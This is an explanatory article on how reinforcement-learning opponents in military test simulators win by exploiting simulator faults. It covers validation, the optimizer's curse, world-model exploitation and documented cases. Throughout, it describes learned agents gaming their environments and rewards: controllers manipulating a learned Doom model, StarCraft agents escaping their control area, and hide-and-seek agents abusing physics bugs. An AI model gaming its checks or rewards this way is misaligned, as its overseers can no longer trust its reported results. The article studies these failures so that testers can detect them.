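# Simulator exploitation by learned opponents and the validity of simulated adversaries in military testing

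## What simulated opponents are for, and what it means for one to be valid

Armed forces test weapons, and the software that flies or drives autonomous vehicles, partly by setting them against simulated opponents. By convention, blue is the side or system under test and red is its opponent. A simulated red force includes modelled equipment, such as aircraft, radars and missiles, and a decision-maker that controls it. For a long time, the decision-maker was either a person or a prewritten script. In some recent projects it is a learned opponent, a red player whose behaviour comes from machine learning, usually from fighting the same battle thousands of times and keeping what works.

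The main reason to want a learned opponent is that it can beat Blue in ways nobody on the test team thought of. Some of those ways would work for a real enemy, but others work only because the simulator is wrong somewhere. A simulator artefact is anything true in the simulator but false in the world it represents, and simulator exploitation means winning by a strategy whose success depends on such an artefact. Testers cannot tell from the score alone whether Blue lost to a clever tactic or an exploited software fault.

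### Why testers simulate the enemy

The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) says that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible", which is the basic case for simulation. Its chapter on *Test and Evaluation Resources* names range safety, security, cost and logistics as the constraints. Testers can also rarely get the enemy's equipment, so they use stand-ins. DOT&E wants more aggressor aircraft with the radars and jammers of a peer adversary, and a mobile target that can imitate a diesel-electric submarine.

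Simulation eases that shortage but doesn't end it, because a threat model, the simulated version of an adversary's equipment, has to be built from intelligence and test data, which are also scarce. According to DOT&E, only two threat models validated by the intelligence community were available for operational testing of recent shipboard electronic-warfare programmes.

Secrecy is another reason to test in simulation. Switching on the F-35's classified sensors in an open-air exercise could let foreign adversaries collect data on them, as FlightGlobal noted in January 2026. The F-35 programme therefore did part of its operational testing in the Joint Simulation Environment, where human pilots fly simulators that run the aircraft's own software. In September 2020, DOT&E still had 64 mission trials to run there. It later said the facility had let it run dense-threat scenarios that it could not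 have completed in open air.

Simulators can also run far more battles than any test range. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) reports running 12,800 simulated battles a day at the US Army Research Laboratory.

Real and simulated forces can also meet in one event. The Air Force Research Laboratory reported that in December 2022 AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified fighter, in twelve test flights over California that included engagements with simulated adversaries. ASDNews' *Navy Demos AI-Enabled Autonomy* (2026) describes a US Navy demonstration in which two autonomous target drones flew to defend patrol positions against two simulated aircraft. Red is still entirely simulated in flights like these, although blue's aerodynamics are real.

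### Scripts, people and learned policies

Human experts have traditionally played the red side, according to *Training Intelligent Red Team Agents Via Reinforcement Deep Learning* (Ballard, 2022). *Design of simulation-based pilot training systems using machine learning agents* describes a similar arrangement in pilot training, where role-players act parts in the simulated scenario while instructors oversee what the trainees learn. Human players bring judgement and some sense of what an enemy commander would accept, but they are expensive and too slow to play ten thousand battles.

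A scripted opponent follows rules that a person wrote. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) describes a typical one for Atlatl, a deliberately simple simulator from the Naval Postgraduate School. The script first compares the strength of the two sides and adopts an offensive or defensive posture. Each unit then attacks a random enemy within range, or, if there is none, moves to the neighbouring hexagon that scores best for closeness to enemies and cities. A tester can read such a script and know roughly what Red will do, but Blue's designers can learn the same thing after a few runs. Scripts also work poorly in situations their authors did not foresee, and good ones are scarce. *Calculated moves*, Toubman's thesis on air-combat training, attributes the narrow variety of virtual opponents largely to a lack of behaviour models.

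Learned opponents get their behaviour from reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step the learner observes the situation, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward, which the designers have tied to outcomes they want, such as destroying an enemy unit. A complete battle is called an episode. The policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, is usually a neural network, and it plays badly at first because its initial settings are random. After each batch of play, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The goal is to maximise the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after, and γ, the discount rate between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. This sum includes realism and doctrine only if a designer adds a term for them.

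How well learned agents perform depends on the size of the problem. In a brigade-scale scenario, Goecks and colleagues compared a learned Blue commander with a rule-based one that military experts had written from doctrine. Blue casualties averaged about 4 units under the rule-based commander and 0.4 under the learned one. Four years later, Black and Darken judged that learned agents did well in small combat simulations and often poorly in larger ones. Learned policies are also opaque, and Ballard notes that they frequently take actions no rational human would choose. For a tester, such actions may be either a warning sign or exactly what the exercise is meant to produce.

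### The parts of a combat simulator

Movement comes first. It covers where units can go, how fast they can travel, and how terrain and physics affect them. Atlatl uses a board of hexagons, while other simulators model flight in detail. Errors in movement can be crude, as when a learned agent in the Army work discovered that its armoured vehicles could cross supposedly impassable terrain.

Sensor models determine what each side knows. The Rapid Exploratory modelling Toolset (RET), an open-source British simulator, models three levels of sensing. Detection gives only an object's position, recognition adds its type, and identification adds which side it belongs to and whether it is a casualty. An information leak occurs when a simulated player receives data that its real counterpart could not obtain. Some commercial games leak information on purpose. The strongest built-in opponent in *StarCraft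 II*, the strategy game that Goecks and colleagues adapted for military use, uses information that players do not have.

Another set of rules decides hits and losses. In Atlatl, every unit starts with 100 strength points and leaves the board when it drops below 50. In Command: Modern Operations, a commercial simulator with many military users, the outcome of each engagement is probabilistic and depends on unit type, sensors, weapons and operator experience.

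The last component is the software interface, through which the learning program reads the state of the battle and sends orders. In OpSim, the military simulator in the Army study, each entity received 17 kinds of information and had 12 possible actions, from "halt" to "call for fire". The interface is part of the model of the enemy, because a policy cannot try an action missing from the list and will use any information it receives, including information no real crew could have.

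Goecks and colleagues add that the simulator should run faster than real time and in many parallel copies. It should also allow domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training so that a policy cannot depend on their exact values. Their own agents needed more than 40 million training steps. Training on that scale favours simple simulators over detailed ones, and procurement reflects this compromise. The UK Ministry of Defence had one tool that was too slow for scenarios with thousands of objects and another that lacked the detail for planning. According to the Accelerated Capability Environment's *New simulation capability boosts UK military advantage*, the solution was a pair of medium-fidelity tools, one of them a reinforcement-learning simulation of missile defence.

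### Verification, validation and accreditation

When officials discuss whether to trust a simulation, they regularly use the terms verification, validation and accreditation. The current US definitions of these terms are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), an instruction that binds the whole department.

- **Verification** is the process of determining that a model accurately represents its developer's description and specifications. It asks whether the programmers built what they set out to build.
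- **Validation** is the process of determining how accurately a model represents the real world, judged from the standpoint of a specific intended use.
- **Accreditation** is the official certification that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose.

Validation compares a model with what the instruction calls a referent, a codified body of knowledge about the thing being modeled. The referent for a Blue missile can include firing records, while the referent for a foreign missile is largely intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on whether a model of non-US forces is valid.

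A simulator is valid only for a particular intended use, and a certificate for one use does not carry over to another. A simulator that leaves out fuel may be good for teaching staff officers to plan but useless for deciding whether an aircraft can loiter for forty minutes.

A simulated opponent's equipment and behaviour need separate evidence. Analysts can check a modelled missile's range against test data, but this does not show whether any enemy commander would fire the missile from where the policy fires it. An expert can read a script's rules and object to them, but can judge a learned policy only by watching it fight, which may mean watching a great many battles.

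### Red Force Response and its 91 per cent

A British project shows how much can depend on this. Red Force Response uses reinforcement learning to train a Red side to find the enemy moves most damaging to a given Blue plan. The consultancy Frazer-Nash developed the tool under a project of Dstl, the UK defence ministry's laboratory. Chance, Pender and colleagues presented it to a NATO audience in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*.

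In its main air scenario, Blue armour advances on two bridges under cover of surface-to-air missiles. Red has to destroy the armour using strike aircraft, fighters, electronic-warfare aircraft and aircraft for suppressing air defences. The simulation covers one hour in ten-second steps over an area of 200 by 100 kilometres. Red units earn a point for each Blue unit they destroy, and those that survive to the end earn another if all the armour has been destroyed. A small penalty that accumulates over time discourages delay.

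After 17,587 training episodes, Red won 91% of its battles against a Blue force that the authors call superior. A human user's plan won 27%. Training and evaluation together took about 16 hours on a single cloud machine.

The learned tactics make some sense. Red's aircraft wait at the maximum range of Blue's air defences until all the suppression aircraft can attack at once, and the strike aircraft follow. Red's fighters hunt down a Blue aircraft assigned to destroy Red's satellite ground station, because Red does better in battles where it keeps receiving satellite data.

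The 91% figure estimates the probability that this policy wins in this simulator, from this starting position, against this Blue. A tester would need to know more before believing that it describes a real enemy. Sampling error is the smallest concern, since the evaluation ran 200 battles and chance accounts for roughly four percentage points either way. The platforms, weapons and sensors were generic, and Chance and colleagues say plainly that they do not represent any real system. The simulator, RET, also leaves out fuel, fatigue, morale and maintenance. A real strike package burns fuel while it waits at the edge of missile range, but in RET waiting incurs only the running penalty. A real force might well have enough fuel to wait for an hour, but the win rate can't show whether it would.

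Red's inputs may also include information that its sensors could not provide. Red units rely on their own sensors and communications, and their only global view of the battle is the satellite's periodic one. Yet the list of what a unit observes about every other unit includes remaining ammunition, which RET's sensor levels do not reveal. If that entry covers Blue's missile launchers, Red knows when they are empty, and a tester would want to see the win rate without that input.

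Blue's behaviour matters just as much. In a separate coastal scenario, where Red won 85% of the time, Blue followed a fixed plan whatever Red did. Ballard trained Red teams against one Blue strategy, then changed the strategy, and found that Red's later success depended significantly on which learning algorithm had trained it. A high score against one Blue strategy is therefore weak evidence of how well Red would do against another.

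Frazer-Nash's *How to solve a Command Team training challenge with AI* (2025) presents the tool as a proof of concept for decision and training support, and the documentation of the *Rapid Exploratory modelling Toolset* leaves validation to each modeller. None of this shows that the project oversold the tool. A planner who wants ideas about what Red might try can use the tactics as they are. But it would be a mistake for a test report to give the 91% as the chance that Blue loses.

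### Three questions and two errors

A tester's doubts about a red victory come down to three questions.

**Could the adversary physically do it?** This covers aircraft performance, fuel, weapon effects, and what red can see and communicate during the fight. A tactic is available if the real adversary could carry it out with its own sensors, equipment, people and knowledge. Red Force Response's tactic of waiting at the edge of missile range is available only if real crews can tell where the edge is and stay there long enough.

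**Could a real enemy find the tactic?** The learned red side had 17,587 rehearsals against the same force it would later meet. A real enemy has exercises, intelligence, its own simulations and perhaps some combat experience, and it may know little about how Blue's software reacts. But an enemy with a decent simulator could run the same kind of search, so it is not safe to ignore an odd tactic just because a human planner would be unlikely to think of it.

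Chance and colleagues concede that a real red commander might not accept the risks their agent takes. The agent's reward partly explains this, since it includes no direct penalty for losing an aircraft, and the agent forfeits only the rewards that aircraft might have earned later. The researchers add that Blue should prepare for such high-risk moves anyway, which is reasonable planning advice but doesn't establish how likely those moves are.

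A tester can misjudge a simulated opponent's win in two ways. The first is to accept a false win, treating a victory that depends on a simulator artefact as proof of a weakness in Blue. Engineers may then spend money or give up real performance to fix a fault that does not exist. The second is to dismiss a real win as a quirk of the simulator, so that Blue goes into service with a weakness that testing had already found.

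Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub (2015), in *Use of the Interval Statistical Procedure for Simulation Model Validation*, call the chance of rejecting a valid model the model builder's risk, and the chance of accepting an invalid one the model user's risk. With a fixed amount of data, a stricter test lowers the user's risk but raises the builder's. Improving this tradeoff requires more data, which they get in their worked example by adding observations of both the model and the real system.

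The parallel fails in two places. Their procedure requires a system that one can observe, and nobody can run forty more battles with the actual enemy to collect data. They also hold that the user's risk should be kept especially small, which makes sense when the danger is trusting a bad model. But when the model has just produced a defeat for Blue, a strict standard of proof also helps anyone who wants to dismiss the result.

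## Why a learning opponent finds the simulator's errors

Every combat simulator contains errors, and a human Red player may use a simulator for years without running into most of them. A learned opponent is much more likely to find them, because training reinforces any behavior that scores well, even when it scores well only because of an error in the simulator.

### The highest score is usually too high

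Let V(s) be the real value of a Red strategy s, measured as the percentage of battles it would win against Blue in reality. Let e(s) be the simulator's error for that strategy. The simulated win rate is then

V̂(s) = V(s) + e(s).

If the errors in simulated win rates average zero across strategies, the simulated win rate of a randomly picked strategy is right on average. But the highest simulated win rate is too high on average, because a strategy is more likely to rank first if it has a large positive error.

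The effect is easiest to calculate when all the strategies are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation σ of 5 percentage points. Picking the highest score then means picking the largest error. With n strategies, the expected size of that error is σ × mₙ, where

mₙ = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve, as in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). For 10 strategies mₙ is about 1.54, so the best of them looks 7.7 points better than it is. For 1,000 strategies mₙ is about 3.24, and the best looks 16 points better. If every one of those 1,000 would really win half its battles, the top one would show a win rate of about 66%.

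A test team can remove ordinary luck from the result by replaying the winning strategy in fresh battles, but the simulator's error is the same in every replay. The 200 evaluation battles behind Red Force Response's 91% win rate therefore corrected only for luck.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In decision analysis, an analyst estimates the value of several options and the client takes the one with the highest estimate. The paper showed that a client who always chooses this way will be disappointed on average, even if each individual estimate is unbiased.

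*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the option with the highest estimate (A) is not underestimated on average. A's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option (B), and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's overestimate is at least as large as B's. B's overestimate averages zero, because which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so A's must average zero or more.

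The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler considered three options with equal gaps between their true values. When the true values are the same, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. It falls to 0.54 when each gap is one standard deviation and to 0.21 when each gap is two, according to Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper. If three strategies had true win rates spaced 10 points apart, and the estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, the strategy with the highest estimate would be overrated by only about one point and would truly be the best 92% of the time.

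So the curse is a reason to discount a winning strategy's score, but not to reject the strategy. If a simulator's errors were about 5 points, selection alone could hardly raise a strategy's score from 50% to 91%. But it is hard to know how large the errors are for the particular strategy a learner has found.

### Shared errors, and errors a policy can steer into

The calculation above assumes independent errors, but similar strategies share errors, which reduces the selection effect. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the expected overstatement becomes σ × mₙ × √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 strategies looks about 11.5 points better than it is. Successive policies in a training run closely resemble one another, so the 17,587 training episodes in Red Force Response amount to far fewer independent tries.

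A shared error still biases the results, though. If the simulator gives all of Blue's missiles too short a range, every Red strategy that faces them looks better than it should. Selection doesn't add to that error or remove it.

A policy's ability to steer has the opposite effect and can matter much more. The calculation treats the learner as choosing from a fixed list, but a policy acts at every step, and its actions help determine which situation comes next. Suppose a collision rule fails in one corner of the map. Ordinary play might reach that corner in one battle in a thousand, so the fault barely affects the average result. A learner that gets there once by accident and collects a reward will go back more often, until most of its battles pass through the corner. Its error then depends on how much the fault is worth, which could be the difference between losing and winning, and a standard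 deviation measured on ordinary play is a poor guide to its size.

Robotics researchers have a related measure. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, treat the unknown physics of a machine, such as its masses, friction and delays, as a set of parameters ξ drawn from a probability distribution. J(θ, ξ) is the expected total reward of a policy with settings θ when the physics is ξ, and Ĵₙ(θ) is the policy's average over n sampled simulators. They define the simulation optimisation bias as

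b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)],

where both maxima are over θ. The first term is the score that perfect training would report on average. The second is the best that any single policy could achieve across the whole distribution. The bias is never negative, because the first maximum comes after the draw and can take advantage of whatever is peculiar about the n simulators drawn. It shrinks as n grows.

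Expected disappointment, in Smith and Winkler's sense, is the sum of b and what Muratore and colleagues call the optimality gap. This gap arises because the policy that looks best in the sample is usually worse than the truly best policy.

Policies trained with only the manufacturer's parameter values solved both tasks in simulation. On the real equipment, they failed in 38 of 40 attempts to balance a ball on a plate and in all 10 attempts to keep a pole upright on a cart. Policies trained with domain randomisation mostly transferred to the real equipment.

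The formula assumes that the real machine is one of the possible draws. That is reasonable when the unknown is the friction in a motor, but not when every version of the simulator omits something, as Red Force Response omits fuel. In that case, b could be close to zero even while Red wins by waiting without using any fuel.

### The agent whose enemies never fired

One of the best-documented cases of a learner exploiting a simulator comes from a video game. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained neural networks to imitate a level of Doom, then trained an agent inside the imitation. Researchers now call such a learned simulator a world model. In this level, monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the player has to dodge. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the level.

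Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random. They trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die in it. They then trained a controller with only 1,088 adjustable numbers entirely on the second network's predictions. They used an evolutionary method, which tried many variants of the controller and built new ones from those that survived longest. Finally, they put the controller into the actual game.

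In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from ever firing in some games. When a fireball did start to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving a certain way, which no move can do in the actual game.

Ha and Schmidhuber offered two explanations. The model had learned from recorded games and was often wrong about situations unlike those in the recordings. The controller also received the model's internal memory as an input, as if a player could read the game engine's variables. This access made it easier for the controller to find movements that manipulated the model directly.

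Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to add randomness to the model. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the next frame is sampled from the model's predictions, and they trained controllers at five temperatures. The table gives average survival in time steps, with standard deviations.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
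| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature the monsters never fire, whatever the controller does, because the model cannot switch from "no fireball" to "fireball". This is an extreme case of an error that affects every policy. Nearly all policies survive, so the controller could score near-perfectly without finding an exploit. It had nothing to learn from, and in the actual game it did slightly worse than random moves. The vanishing fireballs are a different kind of error, which only a policy that moves in the right way can use.

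Anyone choosing among the five controllers by their scores in the model would have picked the one that did worst in the actual game. The best controller came from a model that was harder than the game, and adding more noise than that made training too hard. Ha and Schmidhuber could find the best temperature because they could play the actual game a hundred times at each setting, and no military tester can do that against a real enemy.

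### Learned simulators in 2026

World models are now much larger, and robotics groups use them to train policies that run on real machines. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists model exploitation as the characteristic failure of training policies this way.

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a planner inside a fixed world model to make a simulated robot arm pick up a cube and put it somewhere else. When they examined the failures, they found that one of their two world models predicted successful grasps, with the cube attached to the arm, when the gripper had missed. A better search could not fix this error because the search was already finding what the model rewarded.

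Sommer and Schilling therefore ran the planner in the benchmark environment, added the resulting episodes to the world model's training data, and retrained both the model and the planner. The planner's success rate rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with one world model and from 85.3% to 93.3% with the other, on a task where an arm that does nothing scores 56%. They say that this reduces exploitation but does not eliminate it, and that they cannot yet describe the conditions under which it will recur.

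The problem is worse in long imagined episodes. *WoVR* (2026) describes robot policies trained in a learned video simulator, where small early errors build up until the video shows the robot succeeding when it would really have failed. To limit this, *WoVR* starts imagined episodes close to the decisive moments, so that fewer errors accumulate beforehand.

Short planning horizons can keep the problem small. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a learned model's predicted rewards on a swinging-pendulum task were close to the rewards the policy actually earned, likely because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. The evidence is mild because it comes from thirty test episodes on one task, but it agrees with the theory.

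*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) supplies that theory. It calls two models of the world exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. It proves that when the set of possible policies is large enough (technically, when it contains an open set), any two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The result holds even among nearly optimal policies. The proof covers worlds with finitely many states and actions.

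A rank reversal may be too small to matter, so they also calculate how far ahead one can plan before a reversal larger than ε becomes possible. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest difference, over all situations and actions, between the probabilities that the two models assign to what happens next. The safe horizon is

H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If δ is 1% and the tolerance ε is one step's full reward, H is 11 steps. A battle in Red Force Response lasts 360 steps. Over a horizon that long, δ could be no more than about 0.03% in the simulator's worst situation, even if a tester tolerated reversals worth a tenth of the maximum total reward. No combat model comes with evidence that its error is that small. However, the formula describes the worst case, and a given simulator may do far better.

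Longer search against a simulator can either raise or lower the loss on a more detailed model, so less training is not necessarily safer. Flynn (2026), in *Fidelity Regret*, tested this in the design of genetic circuits, where a simple simulator ranks the candidate designs and a more detailed reference model then scores them. Flynn scored the same search results against two references, on a scale from 0 for the best possible design to 1 for the worst. One reference measured the burden a circuit places on cell growth, which the simple simulator ignores, and the loss on it rose from 0.558 to 0.674 as the search went on. The other measured how clearly the circuit's "on" and "off" signals separate. The simulator and this reference ranked the same design best, and the loss fell from 0.313 to 0.199.

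Both references are calculated from laboratory measurements of individual parts, and growth burden is partly a different goal, not just physics the simulator leaves out. But the searches were identical, so the opposite trends must come from how well the simpler simulator's ranking matched each reference. For a Red opponent, this suggests that extra training increases exploitation where the simulator ranks tactics wrongly and produces a better enemy where it ranks them correctly. Stopping early would reduce the exploitation but also produce a weaker enemy.

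### Simulator errors and reward errors

A learned opponent can also behave absurdly because its designers wrote a bad reward function. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour, separates flawed objectives from flawed environments. Bhamidipaty and colleagues make the same distinction mathematically, defining reward hacking by comparing two reward functions in one world and model exploitation by comparing two worlds under one reward function.

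Red Force Response contains possible examples of both simulator errors and reward problems. Waiting without burning fuel is an error in the simulator. Red's indifference to lost aircraft comes from the reward rather than the simulator, since real aircraft could fly the same attack and suffer the same losses.

A tester can distinguish simulator errors from reward errors by asking whether real forces could make the same moves with the same effect. If they could not, the simulator is wrong and the tactic is unavailable to a real enemy. If they could, but a real enemy would not want the result, the reward is wrong. An enemy is then less likely to choose the tactic but still could, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it as a simulator quirk.

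Some cases could be classed as a flaw in either the environment or the reward. Dharna and colleagues describe agents trained to fight small battles in *StarCraft II* that learned to run outside the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well, and the agents collected the reward. Dharna and colleagues class this as a flaw in the environment because the researchers changed the boundary rules, but say it would have counted as a flaw in the reward if the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving.

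Simulator errors are even harder to distinguish from badly written scoring rules when a learned simulator also generates the reward. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives an example in which a language model simulated a text adventure game. When the player tried to dance in a closet, the model replied that dancing was impossible there but added ten points to the score. The player then tried singing. The error appeared in the reward, but it came from the simulator, since nobody had written a bad scoring rule.

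The two problems need different repairs. Penalizing one exploit leaves the false physics in place, and the learner may find another way to exploit it. Correcting the physics does not fix a Red commander who is indifferent to losses.

### Training both sides

So far Blue has been fixed while Red learns. A Blue force with a fixed plan, as in Red Force Response's coastal scenario, can lose to tricks that any attentive defender would stop. Many projects remove this one important artefact by training both sides, together or in turns, so that the tricks stop working once Blue learns as well.

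Training both sides does not remove errors in physics or sensing, and it lets a second learner exploit them. Red's simulated win rate is V(b, r) + e(b, r), where V is the true win rate, e is the simulator's error, and b and r are Blue's and Red's strategies. Red's training favours combinations where the error is positive, and Blue's favours combinations where it is negative. These effects may roughly cancel, so the score can settle near 50% while both sides depend on false physics. If Blue is fixed, a sudden jump in Red's win rate at least gives testers something to investigate. In a hide-and-seek experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell, both teams ended up exploiting faults in the physics engine.

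Learners can also end up cooperating when their rewards are not exact opposites. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which one learner set the conditions for two others and got more reward when the gap between their scores was wider. This was meant to produce tasks that were hard but fair, but the first learner learned to tell the other two apart and made conditions easy for one and impossible for the other. Something similar could happen in a combat simulator if both sides lost points for every minute of fighting, since both could then gain by ending the battle quickly.

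### Retraining Blue against a false tactic

The worst damage comes when engineers use Red's wins to improve Blue. Suppose Blue's current software would win 80% of battles against real enemy tactics but only 20% against a false tactic that works only in the simulator. Engineers retrain it, and the new version wins 74% against the real tactics and 70% against the false one. If simulated Red uses the false tactic in half its battles and real tactics in the rest, Blue's test score rises from 50% to 72%, even though its win rate in service would fall from 80% to 74%.

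These numbers are invented, but the mechanism requires only a trade-off between the two kinds of opponent. If Red's aircraft can wait for an hour without burning fuel, Blue may learn to save its missiles for a late, massed attack. A real enemy short of fuel would attack earlier and in smaller groups, and Blue would hold its fire for too long. Blue's new defence may also depend on the artefact, for example by working only if waiting aircraft never have to return to base.

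In an extreme case, Ha and Schmidhuber's low-temperature controllers trained against monsters that never fired and scored almost perfectly. Against monsters that fired, they did no better than random moves. That simulated enemy was unrealistically weak, but an unrealistically strong one can mislead Blue just as badly. The rise in Blue's score after retraining then looks like proof that the engineers have fixed a real weakness.

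## Faults in movement, combat rules and software that opponents exploit

Testers who catch the fault behind a false tactic can avoid retraining Blue against it. The documented faults fall into four groups: errors in physics and terrain, combat rules that penalize a tactic too little, gaps between the simulator and the software around it, and a stand-in for Blue that is weaker than the real system. In several cases the learner was Blue or was playing a game with no military content, but a learned Red can exploit faults in the same way.

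### Movement and terrain

A simulator enforces a movement rule only where a programmer has written a check for it. A rule that tanks cannot enter a ravine might hold for a tank driving forward but fail for one that reverses or clips the corner of the forbidden area. Human players rarely find such gaps because they don't try to drive tanks into ravines. A learner starts out moving more or less at random, so it sometimes drives tanks at ravines in ways that expose the gaps.

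In the US Army Research Laboratory's early experiments with a scenario called TigerClaw, the learned commander found that its armour could cross terrain that should have been impassable. In the scenario, a Blue brigade attacks across a wadi, a riverbed that vehicles can cross at only a few points. Goecks and colleagues built the scenario in both StarCraft II and OpSim and do not say which simulator had the fault, but both reward functions favoured a short cut. The StarCraft II version gave 10 points for crossing the wadi, as many as for destroying a Red unit. OpSim's reward subtracted a little at every step for each kilometre still to go.

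Goecks and colleagues warn that such exploits often go unnoticed until someone studies the trained agent's behaviour. A tester can look for them by plotting where each unit went in the battles the agent won, then comparing the unit's positions with the terrain map and its speed with the real vehicle's limits.

A win may still be valid if the opponent's vehicles crossed ground marked "impassable". A person assigned that label to the map, and a real enemy with bridging equipment might get its tanks across. The tester needs to ask whether the ground would stop a real vehicle, as well as whether the move broke the simulator's rule.

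The hide-and-seek experiment that Dharna and colleagues retell had three faults. Two teams of learned agents played in a simulated space with movable boxes, ramps and walls. At first the space had no edge, so the hiders picked up a wall and backed away forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers then enclosed the space and penalised agents for leaving it. After that, the hiders blocked the entrances and the seekers used ramps to get over the walls, as the researchers had hoped.

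Later, the seekers learned to climb from a ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the hiders' shelter. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall, where the seekers could no longer reach it.

Surfing worked because agents could apply a force to themselves whether or not they were touching the ground. A real person standing on a box can't move it this way, because they would have to push against something outside the box. A momentum check would have exposed the fault, since the agent and the box sped up together with no outside force acting on them. Using a ramp to get over a wall would surprise an unprepared defender but breaks no physical law, so how odd a tactic looks is a poor guide to whether it is physically possible.

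### Combat rules that leave out a cost

Suppose one Red tactic should score 40 points and another 50, but the simulator leaves out a 15-point penalty that the first should incur. The first then scores 55, and a good learner will always choose it. If the missing penalty were only 5 points, the first would score 45 and the learner would still choose the second. So a missing penalty changes Red's choice only if it is larger than the true gap between the tactics.

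The damage formula in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated air-combat contest, is the best-known military example, but much simpler rules have the same problem. Goecks and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which learned attackers fought a static defender under Lanchester's equations, a standard model of attrition. For aimed fire between equally effective forces, the equations are

dA/dt = −kD and dD/dt = −kA,

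where A and D are the numbers of attackers and defenders and k is the rate at which each unit destroys enemies. It follows that A² − D² stays constant during the fight. If 100 attackers meet 100 defenders all at once, the two sides destroy each other. If the attackers catch the defenders in two separate groups of 50, the first fight leaves √(100² − 50²) ≈ 87 attackers, and the second leaves about 71.

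Massing against part of the enemy's force is sound practice in real wars too, but these equations leave out its drawbacks, such as losses to artillery while the force assembles. The tester can calculate how much that omission matters. To beat both groups, the attackers need to start the fight with more than √(50² + 50²) ≈ 71 units, so they could lose 29 of their 100 beforehand and still win. If real artillery would destroy 5, they would still win and the tactic deserves attention, but if it would destroy 40, the simulated win is false. In a simulator too complicated for algebra, the tester can add the missing drawbacks at realistic levels and see whether Red still uses the tactic after retraining.

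Designers sometimes set combat values for reasons other than realism. In the StarCraft version of TigerClaw, weapon ranges came from open sources and unit speeds from the scenario's operations order, but Goecks and colleagues estimated damage and health so that the fight would challenge both sides. The learned commander did slightly better than a human player and lost fewer units. Because the damage values were chosen to make the fight close, this result can't show whether real forces would do as well with the same tactics.

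In other cases the reward omits something the simulator tracks. OpSim can rank plans by their use of ammunition and fuel, but the learned commander's reward covered only damage, destruction and distance from the goal. The learned commander committed only its armour and fighting infantry companies, and destroyed an average of 8.4 Red units, compared with 5.4 for the rule-based commander. If it also wasted ammunition, that would be an error in the reward.

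In cybersecurity, the reward may lack a penalty for lost service. *SoK*, a review of reinforcement learning in cybersecurity by McFadden, Foley and colleagues, part-funded by Dstl, gives the example of a network defence policy that locks every account. This policy can earn a high reward if the designers forgot that people need to use the network.

Simulators can also omit the effort that defenders waste on false alarms. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) describes a simulator of attacks on computer networks. With perfect alerts, a rule-based defender averaged −6,147 points, while a defender that did nothing averaged about −81,000. With a 1% rate of false and missed alerts, the rule-based defender fell to −61,653. Without alert errors, the simulator would have made the rule-based defender look far safer than it was, and testers might have missed a weakness that a real attacker could use.

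### Gaps between the simulator and the software around it

Training also needs software that passes orders to the simulator, determines when a battle ends and calculates the score. Different people often write these parts, and a learner can exploit any mismatch between them.

The StarCraft agents found such a mismatch when they left their control area and the game's built-in player fought for them. Each unit had its own learning agent, so winning by fighting required precise control and teamwork, while leaving the area required neither. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers saw rewards rising and assumed the agents were learning to fight, until they looked at the behaviour.

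Units in combat simulators also have default behaviours, such as returning fire without an order. For TigerClaw, Goecks and colleagues switched these off for Blue, so its units fought only on the player's or agent's command. If the defaults stay on, the tester should check the order log for targets that Red's units destroyed without an order from the policy.

Turn-taking is a less obvious software artefact. McFadden and colleagues tested the effect of turn order in MiniCAGE, a simulated network of 13 computers in which a learned defender tries to keep an attacker away from a critical server. The best possible score is zero. A defender that had always moved first in training averaged −17.2 when it moved first and −72.7 when the attacker did. A defender trained with the attacker moving first fell only from −15.8 to −21.0 when the order was reversed. Attackers and defenders on a real network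 do not take turns, so a Red win that disappears when the turn order changes is almost certainly false.
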